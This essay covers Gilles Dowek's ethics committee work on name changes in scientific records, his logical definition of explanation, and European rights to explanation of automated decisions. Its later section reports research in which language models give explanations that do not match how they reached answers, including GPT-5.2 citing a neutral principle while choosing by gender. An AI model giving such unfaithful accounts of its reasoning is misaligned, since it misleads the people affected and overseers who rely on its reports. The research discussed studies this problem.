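Dowek also wrote a play about these subjects with Laurence Devillers and Serge Abiteboul, a specialist in data management. C&F Éditions published it in 2023 as *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who hacked Garoutzia?"). The three had spoken one after another at the 2017 session, Dowek on algorithms, Abiteboul on data and Devillers on machine learning.

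### Names that can change

Dowek's interest in personal data led him to the more practical problem of how databases should handle name changes. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek* (2024), a portrait based on an interview, he was particularly interested in proper names in the digital age and proposed alternative methods that would prioritize respect for the individual and personal choice. His list of papers includes "La dynamique des noms propres" ("The dynamics of proper names"), from 2024.

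By then he had worked on the question for the committee. In April 2022 the president of Inria asked CNPEN how to treat scientists who wanted their former name removed from published articles or archived software. Dowek was one of eight members of the working group, with Tessier and Germain as co-rapporteurs. On 26 June 2023 the members present unanimously adopted *Rétroactivité d'un changement de nom dans les documents scientifiques numériques*. This time the group could follow Dowek's order, so it described why people ask for such changes and what publishers already do before recommending anything.

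People change their names because of gender, religion, nationality, marriage or a name's social associations, and the committee declined to rank these reasons. It saw a conflict between a person's control over how documents identify them and the authenticity of documents on which science depends. Under French law, a name change is not retroactive. Since 2021, some publishers have nevertheless changed names in old articles on request, following principles from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an international body. The principles call for a quick procedure that requires no official papers and for a change that readers do not notice.

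The committee doubted that such a change could be complete or invisible. Copies and citations of the article remain elsewhere, and in many languages grammar reveals the gender of the person mentioned. If a reader connects the two names, the person may suffer, or be in danger in a country that punishes a change of gender or religion. An author can instead deposit a new version in an open archive that keeps the original, but all co-authors must agree, and the change may still be visible.

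The committee preferred a solution that takes the name out of the document:

- The file contains a neutral identifier, such as the number that the Orcid system gives to researchers, wherever it would otherwise mention the person.
- A separate table links this identifier to the person's present and past names. The person controls the table, and a recognised authority maintains it.
- When a reader opens the document, the software looks up the identifier and displays the name the person currently wants.
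- People with a legitimate reason, such as those investigating research misconduct, can consult the earlier names.

The stored document never changes, so its integrity no longer conflicts with the author's choice of name. But the table gathers in one place the link that some people most need to hide, and a leak could expose all of those people. The CNPEN asked that the ethics of governing such a system be considered but left open who should run it.

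The proposal also does little for the scientists who had written to Inria. They wanted changes to work they had already published, and the committee acknowledged that applying the proposal to every existing copy of a document would be difficult or impossible. For such cases, the committee recommended always keeping the original in the archive and studying whether to restrict access to it when a new version appears.

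These identifiers may be the alternatives that the portrait credits to Dowek, but the portrait gives no details. His paper on names is dated a year after the opinion, so he could have brought the idea to the group or developed it from their discussions.

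## Explaining a computer's decision: Dowek's definition

A bank clerk who refuses someone a loan ought to explain why, and in Dowek's view this duty remains when the bank leaves the decision to a computer. Two people can rely on a shared informal sense of what counts as an explanation, but a computer has to generate the explanation along with the decision, so its programmers need a formal definition. Dowek proposed one in his 2023 paper "Explanation: from ethics to logic". He listed the CNPEN as an affiliation, along with Inria and the ENS Paris-Saclay, but the paper is his own work, not the committee's.

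He named four values that an explanation serves. The first is transparency, because the customer wants to know the rules that led to the refusal. The second is equality, because she wants to be sure that the rules are the same for everyone. The third is agency, which she gains if she can use the explanation to improve her application. The fourth is dignity, because an explanation treats her as a rational being on the same level as the clerk.

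Dowek seems to have come to the subject through logic, although the article's title moves from ethics to logic. According to *Philosophy of sciences papers*, the article replaces a text from 2013, six years before the committee existed, called "Une démonstration est-elle une explication ?" ("Is a proof an explanation?").

### Proofs that explain nothing

The simplest definition would be that an explanation of a statement is a logical proof of it. This works well for some statements in geometry, whose proofs show why they are true. For example, the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's three sides meet at one point. The perpendicular bisector of a side is the line that crosses it at its midpoint and at a right angle. In a triangle ABC, every point on the bisector of AB is equally far from A and B, and every point on the bisector of BC is equally far from B and C. The point where these two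 bisectors cross is therefore equally far from A and C, so it also lies on the bisector of AC.

Dowek gave four examples of proofs that don't work this way. One is the 1976 proof by Appel, Haken and Koch that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 and checked one by one that each has a property called reducibility. Dowek thought such a check needs an explanation more than it provides one. If someone drew 1,482 triangles and found that the bisectors met at a single point in every one, people would want to know why.

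A weather forecast is also a proof, in a sense. A program that predicts 19°C in Tokyo tomorrow proves this for a fictional world whose axioms are the equations of the model, and meteorologists can check how closely that world resembles the real one. Each step of the computation seems to explain a little, but there are too many steps for anyone to combine them into a reason why it will be 19°C and not 18°C.

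In Dowek's example of a program that tells cats from dogs, the amount of data is the obstacle to explaining a decision. The program labels a new picture as a dog because the picture is, on average, closer to the dog pictures in a database than to the cat pictures. This explanation doesn't refer to the animal's ears or muzzle, as a person's would.

The last example is an ordinary multiplication, 7678 × 3706 = 28454668. The steps of the calculation prove the result, but Dowek picked the two numbers arbitrarily, and it is hard to imagine what an explanation would look like.

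### Why the answer is all fours

Another multiplication, 12345679 × 36 = 444444444, does seem to need explaining. The result is nine fours, and the first number is the digits 1 to 9 in order without the 8. School multiplication proves this equation too, but the fours still look like an accident.

A better proof starts from the fact that 36 is 9 × 4. Since 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, with nine ones, multiplying both sides by 4 gives nine fours. Nothing here depends on the 4. For every digit n from 1 to 9,

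12345679 × 9 × n = 111111111 × n

and so 12345679 × 63, for example, is 777777777. Lewis Carroll used this as a trick at children's parties. He asked a child for a favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had the child multiply 12345679 by the product.

The explanation is still partial, because someone can ask why 12345679 × 9 consists only of ones. Dowek turned the question round and divided 111111111 by 9 by hand:

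| Step | Number to divide by 9 | Digit of the result | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 31 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 51 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 61 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 71 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 0 |

If the remainder is n, the next number to divide is 10n + 1, which equals 9n + (n + 1). The next digit is therefore n and the next remainder is n + 1, as long as n + 1 is less than 9. This condition fails at the last step, where n is 8. The division then gives 9 with no remainder instead of 8 with a remainder of 9, so the result has no 8.

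The same reasoning applies to longer rows of ones and to other number bases. Dividing a row of twenty-seven ones by 9 gives 12345679012345679012345679. In other bases, the missing digit is always the second highest. Dowek also worked out the party trick for a culture that counts in twenties.

### The definition

According to Dowek, the second proof is explanatory because it proves a general statement generically and then applies it to the case in question. "Generic" means that the proof treats n as an arbitrary digit and does not depend on its value. Nine separate multiplications would also prove the general statement, but not generically.

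Logicians already called this pattern a *cut*. The introduction rule allows a person who has proved A[x] for an arbitrary x to conclude "for all x, A[x]". The elimination rule allows them to go from "for all x, A[x]" to A[t] for a particular t. A proof that introduces "for all", the universal quantifier, and then immediately eliminates it contains a cut on that quantifier. Writing 4 instead of n from the beginning removes the cut. The shorter proof is just as valid, but it no longer makes clear that 4 was only one case among nine. Much of proof theory is about how to remove cuts, but Dowek had found in this loss a reason to keep them.

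The loan example fits the definition if the clerk explains that the bank rejects every application without a guarantor. This general statement needs hardly any proof, because the clerk can treat the bank's rule as an axiom. The word "every" also connects the logic with the value of equality, because it commits the bank to applying the same rule to other people. A customer who knows somebody who got a loan without a guarantor can therefore object.

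For the four-colour theorem there is a general statement, that all 1,482 maps are reducible, but no known generic proof of it. Dowek accepted some divisions into cases. To prove that no whole number has 1800 as its square, two cases are enough. Numbers up to 42 are too small, because 42² is 1764, and larger numbers are too big, because 43² is 1849. One could instead square each of the 43 numbers from 0 to 42 separately, but this would explain less. A proof with 12 cases would fall somewhere in between. Dowek saw no sharp boundary here, and compared the problem to deciding what counts as microscopic. The line may be hard to draw, but a quark is microscopic and a whale is not.

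For the forecast, the picture classifier and the arbitrary multiplication, even the general statement is missing. People can try to find one. For example, it often rains in Strasbourg the day after it rains in Paris, because the prevailing winds blow from the west. If this rule were reliable, it would explain the weather in Strasbourg, but the long numerical computation gives better forecasts. Anyone who insists on an explanation may therefore have to accept a less accurate decision.

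Dowek interpreted one common way of explaining image classifiers in the same terms. For example, a program labels a landscape as having a crescent moon and highlights the small square that contains the moon. This amounts to a claim that any picture containing that square, whatever else is in it, most likely shows a crescent moon. People can test the claim by putting the square into other pictures, which makes it much more useful than a highlighted patch alone.

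### From proofs to small, fast programs

Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, three founders of modern constructive logic, defined a proof of "for all x, A[x]" as an algorithm that takes any x and returns a proof of A[x]. A cut therefore contains an algorithm and an input for it. This led Dowek to define an explanation more broadly, as an algorithm and an input that together yield a proof of the statement.

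Dowek gives the example of a book that arrives by post. The book proves that the postman delivered a book, but it does not explain the delivery. The explanation is that someone ordered it from a bookshop yesterday. The bookshop corresponds to the algorithm, since it turns orders into books, and the order is the input.

The broader definition leads to what Dowek called the weather forecast paradox. The forecasting program and the sensor readings are also an algorithm and an input, so together they would count as an explanation of why it will be 19°C in Tokyo. Dowek answered that the program is too large and takes too long to run for anyone to follow it step by step, so he required the algorithm to be small and fast. He compared this to the way a clerk has to explain a refusal in words the customer understands, and a court has to provide an interpreter for a defendant who doesn't speak the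 country's language.

Size and speed are quantities, so explanation becomes a matter of degree. A shorter, faster program gives a deeper explanation. Dowek also suggested a possible cut-off based on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program and its input together would have to be shorter than the statement they explain.

### Problems with the definition

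The arbitrary multiplication is a problem for the finished definition. School multiplication is a short procedure, and a computer given 7678 and 3706 instantly returns 28454668, with the working as proof. This looks like a small, fast algorithm with an input, but Dowek had presented the same calculation as a proof that explains nothing, and he did not return to it after changing the definition. His cut-off would exclude it, because the instructions for multiplying are longer than the equation. However, it would also exclude the loan example, since the bank's rule and the customer's file are longer than the sentence "the bank refused this application". The cut-off makes more sense for a large batch of decisions, where one short rule can replace a list of a thousand refusals.

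A cut can also be uninformative. The number 3706 is 1853 × 2, and 7678 × 1853 = 14227334. Multiplying both sides by an arbitrary n and then setting n to 2 gives 7678 × 3706 = 28454668. This proof has the same form as the one about the fours, but nobody learns anything from it, whereas Dowek's general statement accounts for the puzzling repeated digit. He held that more general statements explain more, but he gave no test for whether a generalisation is relevant. A bank could exploit this by saying that it refuses everyone whose file is identical to the customer's. That statement is general in form, but it is true of any program that treats identical files alike.

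Dowek himself pointed out the most important limit, which is that an explanation is not enough to make a decision right. If the bank's rule made loans depend on gender, sexual orientation or eye colour, citing the rule would still be an explanation, and the decision would be completely transparent. He considered an explanation a prerequisite for bringing in other values, such as gender equality. This is a little too strong, because an auditor who doesn't know the bank's rules can still compare how often it refuses men and women. But a single customer has no such statistics, so Dowek is probably right in her case.

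The gender rule also gives a customer no agency, since she can't do much about it. Even a harmless rule may not help her. Suppose the bank refuses applicants who have no guarantor and applicants who have a low income, and she has both problems. If the clerk mentions only the guarantor, the explanation satisfies Dowek's definition, but if she finds one, the bank will refuse her again because of her income. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on how language models explain denied requests, points out that when decisions follow fixed rules, an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still leave the person no way to change the outcome. To give her agency, the bank would have to name every reason that was enough on its own to refuse her.

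### When the stated rule is not the one the program used

Dowek's definition requires an algorithm that leads to the decision, but the computer need not have used that algorithm. This distinction hardly matters when a programmer has written the bank's rule into the software, but it matters a great deal when a system has learned from data and then generates an explanation of its decision.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers' method captures only part of what happens inside the model, but it was enough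 to show that this explanation did not match the computation.

Carrying the 1 is an excellent explanation, in Dowek's sense, of why 36 + 59 is 95, because it is short, fast and general. But it doesn't explain why the model answered 95. This does little harm in arithmetic, because the sum is 95 whatever method is used. A loan decision has no correct answer independent of the bank's rules, so citing a plausible rule that the program never applied could completely mislead a customer who was refused.

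One can test a model's stated reason without looking inside the model, by checking whether the reason holds in other cases. This is close to Dowek's idea that an explanation contains a general statement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave a company. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Five models then predicted, first without the explanation and then with it, how that model would answer in a similar case, which usually differed in only one or two features.

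For every model, the explanations removed between 11 and 37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so the models seem to have some knowledge of their own criteria. But 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. The rate was about 7% for the leading models.

In one of these cases GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The stated principle was general, but it did not describe how the model behaved, and it hid the kind of rule that Dowek wanted explanations to expose. Such bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations,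 though. In predictions of people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex or race did not.

Reasons that are right most of the time are valuable to an auditor who looks at thousands of decisions, but much less useful to a customer who gets one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading. The safest way to meet Dowek's standard is probably to use a short, readable rule for the decision, so that the explanation is the computation itself. As with the weather in Strasbourg, this may make the results somewhat less accurate.

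### The legal right to an explanation

European judges have dealt with a case very similar to Dowek's. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. EU data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison.

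In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the result and of how the mechanism works. It added that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Dowek had given much the same reason for denying that the forecasting program explains the forecast. The court also held that a company cannot avoid this duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

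The court went further than Dowek on one point by requiring the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", not merely a rule that fits the decision. US law has a similar requirement for refusals of credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors that the system scored. Otherwise the lender could cite an innocent factor when the real one was a protected characteristic.

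On another point, the Court of Justice of the European Union may accept less than Dowek does. It suggested that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank might say that it would have granted the loan if her income had been €200 higher. A company can work this out even for a learned model that follows no readable rule, and it is often what the customer most wants to know. But she learns nothing from it about how the bank treats other applicants, so it serves agency better than equality.

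Companies may also object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. This is a difficulty for Dowek's approach, since a rule short enough to explain a decision is also easy to copy. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this objection must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

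Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It covers harmful decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so the new one should matter most where an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

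On paper, the right already exists. The reference page *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as its date of application. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but the amending text published by the Council of the EU (2026) does not mention Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also notes in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that the Act's general date of application did not change.

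Article 86 may not help many people yet. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps using its present scoring system from Article 86 as well. Until a court rules otherwise, a customer whose loan application a computer has rejected would probably do better to rely on the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.
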